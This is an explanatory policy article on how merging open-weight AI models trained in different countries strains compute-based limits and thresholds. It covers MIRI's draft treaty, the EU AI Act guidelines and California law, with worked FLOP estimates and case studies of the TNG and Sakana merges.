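# Who is responsible for AI models merged from weights released by developers in several countries

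## What is a merged model, and what would a compute limit restrict?

A merged model is an AI model made by combining the weights of two or more existing models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in a large language model, and they determine how it behaves. Merging takes almost no computing, which complicates AI governance proposals that would cap the computing used to train a model. Someone could merge several models, each trained lawfully under the cap, into one whose parts together took more computing than the cap allows. If the parts came from developers in different countries, it is unclear whether anyone has broken the rule, and if so, who.

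### How people make and merge models

Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pre-training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Post-training is any training after that, for instance to make the model follow instructions or write better code. Some developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can run it, post-train it further or merge it with other models. The assembler is the person or organisation that merges the models, and the parents are the models that go into the merge. An upstream developer is one who trained and released a parent, or an earlier model from which a parent descends.

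The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. A toy model with only two weights, 2.0 and 5.0, shows how this works. One developer trains it further on legal texts and ends up with 2.4 and 5.0. Another trains the same original on medical texts and gets 2.0 and 4.6. The merged model has the average weights, 2.2 and 4.8, which keep half of each developer's change. A common refinement, task arithmetic, adds both changes to the original at full strength, which gives 2.4 and 4.6. Neither method needs training data or further training. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that the merged model is no larger than one of the models that went into it and takes the same compute to run.

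Merging even large models takes little computation. Averaging three models with 100 billion weights each takes two additions and one division per weight, or about 3×10^11 operations in total. One H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so loading the files takes longer than the arithmetic.

How well a merged model works depends heavily on whether its parents descend from the same earlier model. A network's internal units have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same thing with their units in different positions. For example, suppose a tiny network takes a number x and outputs max(0, 3x) + max(0, −x). A second network has the same two units in the opposite order and gives the same output for every x. Averaging the two networks position by position gives both units the weight 1, the mean of 3 and −1, so the merged network outputs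 2·max(0, x). For x = −1, each parent outputs 1 but the merged network outputs 0. A network with L layers of n units has (n!)^L such equivalent orderings, and two developers who train from scratch will almost never arrive at the same one. According to Song and Zheng, this is why plain averaging of independently trained networks typically ruins the result. Researchers can reorder the units before averaging, though mismatches can remain.

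Post-training from a common ancestor avoids most of this trouble because it leaves the units where pre-training put them and moves the weights only a short distance. Song and Zheng also give a bound on the averaged model's loss (its error). That loss exceeds the mean of the two parents' losses by at most (β/8)·d², where d is the distance between the parents' weights and β measures how sharply the loss can curve, so doubling the distance quadruples the maximum excess.

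### What FLOP measure, and why regulators count them

FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform during training. The count is a total for the whole job, not a speed. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, training a model with 20 billion weights on 6.7 trillion tokens takes about 8×10^23 FLOP.

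Regulators would presumably prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can tell what a model can do until after it is trained, and by then it may be too late. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, gives this as the main reason for counting FLOP instead. A developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. More training compute also roughly means a more capable model.

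Training compute tracks capability only roughly. Better algorithms and data yield a more capable model from the same compute, and MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. The effect of post-training compute is less well understood than that of pre-training compute, and people still disagree about how to count compute. Merging adds another difficulty, though this is an inference and not a point MIRI makes. The FLOP count works as a stand-in for capability because a better model normally needs more training, which requires chips that inspectors can find. Any capability that merging adds comes without that extra training or those chips.

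A compute limit forbids training above a stated number of FLOP. A compute threshold allows the training but gives a developer who crosses it duties such as testing or reporting. The difference matters a lot for merged models, because a dispute under a threshold would be over who has to report, while a dispute under a limit would be over who broke the rule.

### Where compute limits stand in December 2026

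The best-known domestic rules set compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it includes fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in the count. A commenter on MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong cited both figures to show how far MIRI's thresholds are below those in current law.

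No international compute limit appears to be in force, judging by reports of this autumn's diplomacy, none of which mentions one. In late September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the outcome of the same summit as a channel for talks on safety. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They reached an understanding that no major military operation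 should start without a human involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but it does not cover training. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's article on the bill, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), gives no FLOP figure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's computing used for research on making AI more capable; their worked example sets the cap at 15%. Such a cap would depend on how a company uses its chips, so it would hardly matter which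 models a merged model was made from. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when an agreement should relax its limits, and treats the agreement as one that states have yet to make.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest text with compute limits. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published it in November 2025 as a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. In the abstract of the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

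The draft contains three numbers and calls all of them thresholds, although the first two are limits:

- **10^24 FLOP** for training. Parties must ban any training run above it.
- **10^23 FLOP** for post-training. Parties must ban any post-training run above it.
- **10^22 FLOP** for monitoring. Above this a run may go ahead, but the party must first report it to the agreement's technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing, on site. Below this number nobody needs to ask.

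MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, repeats the numbers. MIRI set them low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the technical body could change them later. MIRI estimates that training at 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. Two open-weight models from 2025 used more compute than that: DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much, and gpt-oss-120B about five times.

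The second number, the 10^23 limit, is worded more broadly than its purpose requires. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that it is meant for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, many of them with open weights. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people from using those, but say it would be feasible to stop large modifications to them through post-training. However, the definition of post-training covers any training run after a model's pre-training, whatever the model's age, so on a plain reading the limit applies to new models too.

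The same note shows how merging might go undetected. The drafters expect to catch large modifications because these take a lot of computing. The draft would require every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A merge can change every weight in a model without using a cluster that powerful.

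### A case with five states

Suppose an agreement with the draft's three numbers binds states A, B, C, D and E. All the training takes place after the agreement comes into force, so none of the models is exempt because of its age.

| Who | State | What they do | Training compute | Limit for that run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base developer | A | Trains a base model and releases the weights | 8×10^23 FLOP | 10^24 |
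| Three further developers | B, C and D | Each post-trains the base model and releases the result | 9×10^22 FLOP each | 10^23 |
| Assembler | E | Merges the three post-trained models | Almost none | Disputed |

Each of the four training runs is above 10^22 FLOP, so its developer reported it and got the inspectors' approval. Each run is below its limit, but the four total 1.07×10^24 FLOP. In the basic version, no developer knew what the assembler would do. The three parents all descend from state A's model, and averaging has the best chance of working when models share an ancestor.

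In a variant without a base model, three unrelated developers in B, C and D each train a model from scratch with 4×10^23 FLOP and release it, and the assembler in E merges the three. The total is again above 10^24 FLOP. The legal question looks simpler here because the parent models share no training compute. The merge itself would be harder, because averaging requires models with the same architecture, and without a shared ancestor plain averaging would probably produce a broken model.

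The draft's training ban binds states. Each party agrees not to conduct such runs or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to conduct them. A company or private person would be responsible under whatever national law the party passed to implement the ban. The draft presumes that unauthorised development that breaches its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and MIRI's summary lists the responses open to other states, from trade restrictions to, in the extreme, a targeted military strike.

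The assembler is the obvious first candidate for responsibility, having produced the merged model, but did no training in the ordinary sense. The upstream developers did all the training, about three quarters of it in state A, and all of them followed the rules and had approval. Their home states, which have jurisdiction over their work, allowed the training runs and the release of the weights. State E, where the merging happened, may have had no report or chip cluster to inspect.

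A sixth state could also be involved if the developer in A had rented its chips abroad, because the training would then have taken place in another government's jurisdiction. Chinese entities, for example, can rent computing power in overseas data centres, and the US Commerce Department tightened controls on those centres in November, AsiaOne reports.

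## What has been built from other developers' weights, and how much does merging add?

Companies have merged other developers' models across borders since at least 2024. Neither of the two best-documented cases involved a compute limit, but both resemble parts of the five-state case.

### A German merge of Chinese models

In late April 2025 TNG Technology Consulting, a company in Munich, released DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, a merge of two models whose weights the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while V3-0324 answers directly and much more briefly. DeepSeek had built both on the same earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. TNG wanted a model as capable as R1 but with shorter output.

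Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, explain how TNG did it. The DeepSeek models have 671 billion weights each, most of them in "experts", small sub-networks that sit side by side in a layer. For each token, a router picks 8 of a layer's 256 experts, while other parts of the network process every token. The weights are stored in 91,991 blocks called tensors, and because the parents have the same architecture, every tensor in one has a counterpart in the other. The merge then takes four steps:

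1. Choose which tensors may change, either all of them or only those of the routed experts. The rest come from V3-0324 unaltered.
2. Choose R1's share, λ, between 0 and 1. Each new tensor is (1 − λ) times V3-0324's plus λ times R1's.
3. If desired, set a threshold and leave alone any tensor in which the parents differ by less than that.
4. Save the result in the original file format, so that existing software can run it.

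For the model it released, TNG changed only the experts and set λ to 1. At that setting, the formula copies R1's experts into V3-0324 without any arithmetic on the weights, so the merge takes zero FLOPs.

TNG also tried many other settings and was surprised that none produced a broken model. General ability rose smoothly with R1's share, but the marker that ends R1's reasoning appeared abruptly. Merged models mostly left it out when R1's share was below about one half, and usually produced it from 0.504 upwards. An assembler can therefore turn a visible behaviour on or off by changing the proportions very slightly.

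Klagges and colleagues report that the Chimera performed at about R1's level with about 40% fewer output tokens. They measured ability by averaging scores on two tests, one of competition mathematics and one of conversation. TNG later switched to harder tests and acknowledged that the Chimera trailed R1 by more than it had first published. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the Chimera scored 58.3% and R1 scored 70.0%. By late May 2025, one hosting platform was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day with the Chimera.

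In July 2025 TNG (2025) announced a successor, R1T2, with a third DeepSeek parent, R1-0528. TNG's model card, *DeepSeek-TNG-R1T2-Chimera* on Hugging Face, compares it with all three parents. (TNG measured the merged model itself and mostly took the parents' scores from published results.)

| Test (% correct) | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | Merged model R1T2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 82.3 |
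| AIME 2025, mathematics | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 70.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot, coding | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 64.4 |

The merged model scores below its best parent on every one of these tests. It beat all three parents on a measure of how often a model makes things up, with a rate of 5.5% against 7.7% for the best parent. Its main attraction was lower running cost, since it ran more than twice as fast as R1-0528, but it offered no new level of ability to someone who already had that model.

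TNG released R1T2 under the permissive MIT licence. New duties under the EU's AI Act were to apply from 2 August 2025. On the model's Hugging Face card, TNG recommended that every user in the EU study the requirements and assess their own compliance, or stop using the model in the EU after 1 August. This advice leaves open whether DeepSeek or TNG owed any of the duties. On its *DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera* card, TNG refers readers who want guidance on risks and unsuitable uses to guidelines that Microsoft wrote for a different model derived from DeepSeek's.

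The Chimeras are an imperfect match for the five-state case. They involve two countries but only one upstream developer, and training R1 alone took about four times the compute that the draft agreement would allow. If DeepSeek had trained R1 under such an agreement, it would have breached the agreement before any merge.

### A Japanese merge with parents from several makers

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, made a merge in 2024 that is closer to the five-state case. The models involved have 7 billion weights each, which is very small by today's standards. Sakana wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Some existing models were good at Japanese and others were good at mathematics, but none excelled at both.

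The starting point was task arithmetic, which Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, write as

θ_new = θ_base + Σ λ_k τ_k, where τ_k = θ_k − θ_base.

Here θ_base is the shared ancestor's weights and θ_k is parent k's weights. The difference τ_k, called a task vector, is the change made by parent k's post-training, and λ_k sets how much of it to add. In the earlier toy example, the task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.4). Setting both λ's to 1 adds them at full strength, and setting both to ½ gives the plain average. The formula needs a shared ancestor, because without one there is no θ_base to subtract.

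Task vectors can also conflict. If one parent raises a weight by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, adding the changes cancels both. A method called TIES discards small changes, determines whether the parents' combined change to each weight is positive or negative, and averages only the changes in that direction. Another method, DARE, deletes a random fraction p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. Sakana combined the two methods and used separate settings for each layer of the network.

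That leaves too many settings to try by hand. Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024) reports that the team first tried merging Japanese and mathematics models manually and found no good recipe. They then used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates a batch of recipes, scores the resulting models on Japanese mathematics questions, and builds the next batch from the best. After 100 to 150 generations, the best model solved significantly more of a separate set of test questions than any of its three parents. It also averaged higher on nine general Japanese tests than an earlier leading model with 70 billion weights.

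The search used little computing, which was needed because each candidate had to answer questions. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token. Assuming 10,000 candidates that each wrote 500,000 tokens, the search would have needed about 7×10^19 FLOP. The true total would have to be over a hundred times larger than this estimate to reach the draft agreement's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It is also unclear whether picking the best of many untrained mixtures counts as training.

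The model card for Sakana AI's *EvoLLM-JP-v1-7B* lists its three parent models and links to the accounts that published them. All three were further-trained versions of a Mistral model, according to *Model Merging Evolves*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The bibliography of *Merging in a Bottle* (2024), a later paper on merging, credits one of the three, Abel, to Ethan Chern and six colleagues.

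| Model | Part in the merge | Maker | Maker's country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | Shared ancestor | Mistral AI | France |
| Shisa Gamma 7B v1 | Parent, for Japanese | Leonard Lin's team, under the account name augmxnt | Unclear |
| WizardMath 7B V1.1 | Parent, for mathematics | WizardLM, a team linked to Microsoft | United States, by the company's seat |
| Abel 7B 002 | Parent, for mathematics | GAIR, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University | China |
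| EvoLLM-JP-v1-7B | Merged model | Sakana AI | Japan |

The last column shows where the makers are based, which may not be where they trained the models. Microsoft, for example, has research staff in several countries. An account name is enough to download a parent model, but it does not identify the maker's home state. Listing the states involved therefore takes some investigation even for this well-known merge, and the list remains incomplete.

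The upstream developers did not necessarily know about the merge. Lin (2024) writes in *Sakana AI Evolves Models with shisa-gamma-7b-v1* that his team learned "to our complete surprise" that Sakana had built on their model, which explained a recent rise in downloads. In the basic version of the five-state case, the upstream developers are in the same position.

The licence also depended on the choice of parents. Sakana AI put the merged model under Microsoft's research licence "due to the inclusion of the WizardMath model". It released a sister model, *EvoLLM JP A v1 7B*, under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The hosting company Featherless lists another mathematics model, Arithmo2 Mistral 7B, in place of WizardMath among the sister model's parents. An assembler who dislikes one parent's terms may therefore be able to swap it for another, which limits what an upstream developer can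 achieve through a licence.

### What merging adds when nobody picks the parents carefully

TNG and Sakana published merges that had worked. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merges of models that nobody had selected to work well together. They started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and collected twelve further-trained versions of each that anyone can download. They merged fifteen random groups each of two, four, six, eight and ten of these versions, and then all twelve. They used six merging methods and tested every result on sixteen standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

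Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, gave reliable gains, and they were small. The base models averaged 55.3% across the benchmarks. Merging two parents with task arithmetic left that average almost unchanged (−0.02 points), merging four added 0.50 points, and merging all twelve added 1.02. TIES and Model Stock added little more than a tenth of a point. Two newer methods lowered the average with twelve parents, TSV-Merge by 2.4 points and Iso-C by 5.4. Subspace Boosting, applied on top of task arithmetic, roughly matched plain task arithmetic with twelve parents but lost 4.5 points with two. Hitit and colleagues attribute the losses to methods that move the weights too far from the base model, out of the region where it works well.

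These are gains over the base model. The individual parents were on average 1.1 points worse than their base, so merging produced a slight improvement from models that were mostly worse than the base. Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single parent for three of the four base models. That claim is hard to rely on because, in the same table, three quarters of the individual versions of the smaller Qwen model outscored the one reported as best, which is impossible.

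A gain of about one point is compatible with Sakana's result because the two experiments measured different things. Hitit and colleagues drew parents at random, fixed the settings in advance and averaged over sixteen tests. Sakana picked parents with complementary skills and searched for the recipe that did best on one kind of task that needed both skills. An average can also hide a large change on a single test. The biggest improvement on any one benchmark was 13%, and it came from Iso-C, the method with the worst average. The low average is therefore little reassurance to a regulator worried about one particular dangerous ability, because someone seeking that ability would choose suitable parents and search for the best recipe, as Sakana did.

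### Models without a shared ancestor

All the merges so far joined relatives. The previous section gave one reason why averaging unrelated models fails, namely that their internal units come in different orders. Song and Zheng also describe the problem geometrically. Picture every possible setting of the weights as a point on a map and the model's loss as the height of the ground. Training moves downhill into a basin. Models post-trained from one ancestor usually stay in its basin, so the point halfway between them is also low. Two models trained from scratch end up in different basins, with a ridge between them. The height of the ridge is called the loss barrier:

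ΔL = max over α of L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂)), with α running from 0 to 1.

Plain averaging takes the midpoint between two models (α = ½), where the loss may be high. Low-loss paths often connect separate basins, but they curve, and averaging follows a straight line. Reordering the units lowers the loss barrier between the models, though the merged network's internal signals can still have the wrong strength. Unrelated developers also rarely choose the same number of layers or the same layer width, which leaves many weights with no counterpart to average with.

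Several groups tried to get past these obstacles in 2026. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (Fan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) averaged Qwen models of different sizes. The smaller model was first padded with zeros and neutral values to match the larger one's shape, which barely changes how it behaves. With Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion weights, which scored 0.7044 and 0.7424, the best mixture reached 0.7525. A Qwen3 pair gained more, going from 0.7427 and 0.7474 to 0.7744. However, the mixtures that worked were at least 96% one model, and performance collapsed when either model's share was between 10% and 90%.

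Some of the benefit did not require a second model. In a variant that mixed a cut-down 32-billion-weight model into one with 3 billion, the merge raised the score on school mathematics problems from 0.6566 to 0.7028. Adding random noise of a similar size instead raised it to 0.6808, about half the gain. On a test of logical inference, noise accounted for far less of the gain. All the models came from one developer, so the experiment does not show what would happen with models from unrelated developers.

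Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, matched units across models by how they respond to the same texts, then transferred weights from larger models into models with 1 billion weights. On humanities questions in Malay, the small model's score rose from 42.3% to 46.2% after merging with an 8-billion-weight model, and to 48.8% after some further training. The size of the source model made little difference. With the further training included, the score was 47.7% with a 1-billion-weight source and 49.2% with a 32-billion-weight source.

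Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, merged adapters across separate model families, from Qwen and Mistral to Llama. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that hold the results of post-training, so this was not a merger of whole models. The method also requires training a separate network on 300 examples per task. On extracting information from text, a Llama model that received Qwen's adapters scored 71.4, against 67.6 for the same model trained only on the small data set. Training Llama directly on each task gave 78.4. Adding Mistral adapters as a second source brought no further gain.

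*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) combines two models, RWKV and Pythia, without changing the weights of either. Text runs through the first layers of one model, a trained adapter translates the intermediate result, and the last layers of the other model finish the processing. The two models have different architectures, but the team chose a pair with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), number of layers and layer width to make the job easier. Even so, no combination matched Pythia alone on multiple-choice questions.

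### What the parents contribute, and what the assembler does

In every one of these experiments, nearly all of the merged model's ability came from training that other people had done. The assembler added little to average scores but had a larger part in determining what the model can do. TNG could switch R1's reasoning format on or off by slightly changing one number. Sakana produced a combination of skills that no parent had, using a search that its own staff could not replace by hand, and the maker of one parent knew nothing about it. A rule based on who supplied the capability would therefore place responsibility mainly on the upstream developers, while a rule based on who chose and could foresee the result would place it mainly on the assembler.

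The basic version of the five-state case, with a shared base model from state A, is technically realistic, since both real merges had that structure. The assembler's gain in E is less certain. With three parents, the results of Hitit and colleagues suggest a gain of between zero and half a point on general tests, and possibly much more on a task that needs several parents' specialities at once. The merged model would perform roughly like state A's base model with some added skills, not like a model trained in a single run with 1.07×10^24 FLOP. But each parent in the case had 9×10^22 FLOP of post-training, more than a tenth of what the base model took. Heavier post-training gives each parent more to contribute but can also move the parents further apart, which makes averaging riskier. None of these experiments varied the amount of post-training to see which effect is stronger.

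The variant with three models trained from scratch is much less plausible at present. Their combined training compute of 1.2×10^24 FLOP is above the limit, but none of the 2026 methods came close to adding together the abilities of separately pre-trained models. The methods may improve, and the experiments only covered models with up to 32 billion weights. For now, developers who wanted to split one large training effort would do better to train a common ancestor first and divide up only the post-training.

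## Whose training compute counts towards a merged model?

The European Commission's written rule on merging uses a summed count, which gives a merged model the training compute of all its parents. The draft agreement is better read as using a per-run count, which compares each training run separately with the limit. The five-state merge breaches the limit on a summed count but not on a per-run count.

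### The European rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, and an annex covers how to add up training compute. If someone makes a model by merging or averaging weights, its total should include the compute used to train those weights. The same applies to a developer who starts a training run from existing weights. The annex makes no exception for training by another developer or in another country, so the assembler in E would have to count the runs in A, B, C and D.

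The annex also does not scale a parent model's compute by its share of the merge. When Fan and colleagues averaged Qwen models of different sizes, one model made up at least 96% of each mixture that worked. Under the Commission's wording, the other model's training compute would still count in full.

The rule is clearest for the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Here the Commission counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the sentence on merging refers to this total. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Training the parent models updated their own weights, and it is arguable whether that also counts as updating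 the merged model's weights. This uncertainty may rarely matter, because a model below 10^23 FLOP still qualifies as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The rule on merging appears unchanged since July 2025. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary by a legal scholar at the University of Trento, dates the guidelines' formal adoption to November 2025, but in May 2026 the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still showed the July 2025 date and listed no revision. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but they did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act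 Amendments Enter Into Force*.

### Why distillation counts differently

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, but it does count the compute used to generate the training text, including text the developer discards, unless the text is publicly accessible.

Distilling the models gives a much lower count than merging them. Suppose the three post-trained models in the five-state case have 20 billion weights each and together write 10 billion tokens of private training text. At two operations per weight per token, generating the text takes 4×10^20 FLOP. The count for a student trained on it would include that amount plus the student's own training compute, but none of the 1.07×10^24 FLOP used to train its teachers. An assembler who wanted to avoid the summed count could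 therefore distil the models instead of merging them, though this would take more work and more chips.

Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a possible loophole in which a company trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offers it in the EU, and sells a smaller student model there. This might fail because the AI Act also allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities. Harned also discusses "mixture of agents", in which several models read and improve on each other's answers. Six openly available models combined this way beat GPT-4o on a test of conversation, and Harned thought it unclear how compute thresholds would apply. The Commission's sentence on merging probably does not cover such a system, because it doesn't merge the models' weights.

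One possible justification for treating distillation and merging differently is that a student model has to be trained, on chips that inspectors can find, while merging adds almost no compute to what was used to train the parent models.

### American definitions

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out later fine-tuning. The article cites California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, as an exception because it took fine-tuning into account. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3×10^25 operations would have become a separate covered model. With less fine-tuning, or with other kinds of modification, it would have been a derivative of the original. Merging needs no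 fine-tuning, so a merge of covered models would probably have been a derivative, with no need to add up the parents' compute. While the bill was pending, Harned warned that merging could make a model's training compute harder to determine.

SB 53, the law California later adopted, counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model, so another developer's original run appears to count. But the wording fits a model with a single predecessor, and it leaves unclear whether the original runs are added together when a model is merged from three others. This matters little in practice for now, because the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, almost a hundred times the total in the five-state case.

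### Is merging a training run under the draft agreement?

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (here, its weights) by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Their examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses from outside the model, such as λ, which sets each parent's share in a merge.

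Plain averaging probably falls outside this definition. It is a computational process that changes the weights, but it follows a fixed formula. A 2025 tutorial at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, describes the core method as linear interpolation, which means choosing a point on the straight line between two models. In the toy example from earlier, averaging gives 2.2 and 4.8 whether those weights work well or badly. The definition requires a method of search or learning, and a fixed formula is neither. That requirement would still apply if "optimize" simply meant "improve", as an opponent could argue on the grounds that people average models to get a better one.

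A search for the best recipe is different because it probably counts as a training run. Sakana's evolutionary algorithm, for example, is a search method, each candidate has its own weights, and the aim is a higher score. The words "large-scale" qualify one of the examples and not the definition, so they don't exclude a small search. Because the search takes place after pre-training, it would count as post-training. There is no clear line between the two cases, since an assembler who makes a dozen averages by hand and keeps the best one has also done a small search.

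By the earlier estimate, a search like Sakana's uses far too little compute even to require a report, so counting it as a training run would not put a merge over the limit. A merge could exceed the limit only if its total included the compute from the parent models' earlier training runs.

The draft's operative text suggests that compute from earlier training does not count towards a merged model. Article IV bans "any training run" above the limit and requires a FLOP estimate for each run. A separate limit allows up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training on models that already exceed 10^24 FLOP. This allowance would make no sense if earlier training counted towards the new run, because the first additional operation would then be illegal. However, a note by Scher and colleagues describes the limits as applying to the total operations used to train an AI, which sounds more like a summed count. The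 per-run count is the better reading, because the operative text and the structure of the limits should outweigh one phrase in a note, but this is an inference from the wording.

The agreement's technical body could propose a new definition that covers merging. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change the FLOP limits for thirty days, but lowering them would not stop a merge, which uses almost no FLOP. Article I forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", so it would apply to a merge that approached superintelligence.

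### Adding up the compute

There are two ways to do a summed count when the parents share an ancestor. Let B be the compute for the base model and P₁ to Pₙ the compute for post-training each of n parents. Counting every run once gives

B + P₁ + … + Pₙ.

Adding the parents' individual totals gives

nB + P₁ + … + Pₙ,

which counts the base model n times. In the five-state case B is 8×10^23 FLOP and each P is 9×10^22, so the results are:

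- counting every run once: 8×10^23 + 3 × 9×10^22 = 1.07×10^24 FLOP
- adding the parents' totals: 3 × 8.9×10^23 = 2.67×10^24 FLOP

| Merged model | Largest single run | Every run once | Parents' totals added | Limit or threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-state case | 8×10^23 | 1.07×10^24 | 2.67×10^24 | 10^24 (draft limit) |
| Three parents trained from scratch | 4×10^23 | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 | 10^24 (draft limit) |
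| TNG's R1T2 | 3×10^24 | about 6×10^24 | about 1.2×10^25 | 10^25 (EU threshold) |

Counting each run once is more sensible. Developers sometimes average several snapshots of a model from late in a single training run. If they averaged ten such snapshots of state A's base model, adding the snapshots' totals would give nearly 8×10^24 FLOP, although the training took only 8×10^23. The Commission does not say explicitly how to treat a shared ancestor. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which fits counting each run once, since state A's run happened only once.

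Even on this method, the result depends on the number of parents. A merge of the models from B and C would total 9.8×10^23 FLOP, just under the limit, and adding the model from D brings the total to an estimated 1.07×10^24, just over it. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The actual total could therefore be anywhere from about 7.5×10^23 to 1.4×10^24, and an honest assembler might report a figure on either side of the limit.

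The post-training limit is stricter for this merge. The three post-training runs add up to 2.7×10^23 FLOP, above the limit of 10^23, and any two of them add up to 1.8×10^23. If the merged model were treated as one large modification of state A's base model under a summed count, merging two parents would be enough to breach the limit. An agreement that adopted a summed count would have to specify which runs to add up for which limit.

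The compute total for R1T2, a merge of three DeepSeek models, depends on how the parents' training runs are counted. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, the shared ancestor, and about 4×10^24 for R1. If the second figure includes the first, R1's own post-training took roughly 10^24, though both figures are rounded. Suppose the other two parents, V3-0324 and R1-0528, each took 10^24 on top of V3. Counting every run once then gives 6×10^24 FLOP (3 + 1 + 1 + 1), which is below the EU threshold. Adding the parents' totals counts V3 three times and gives 1.2×10^25 (4 + 4 + 4), at which the AI Act would presume systemic risk.

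The assumed 10^24 FLOP for each of the other two parents is a guess, but the first result does not depend much on it. With every run counted once, the total would pass the threshold only if post-training for V3-0324 and R1-0528 took more than 6×10^24 FLOP combined, three times the assumed amount. The second result is less certain, because an error of 30% could put it under the threshold. If DeepSeek trained R1-0528 from R1 instead of directly from V3, the first total would still be 6×10^24 and the second would rise to 1.3×10^25.

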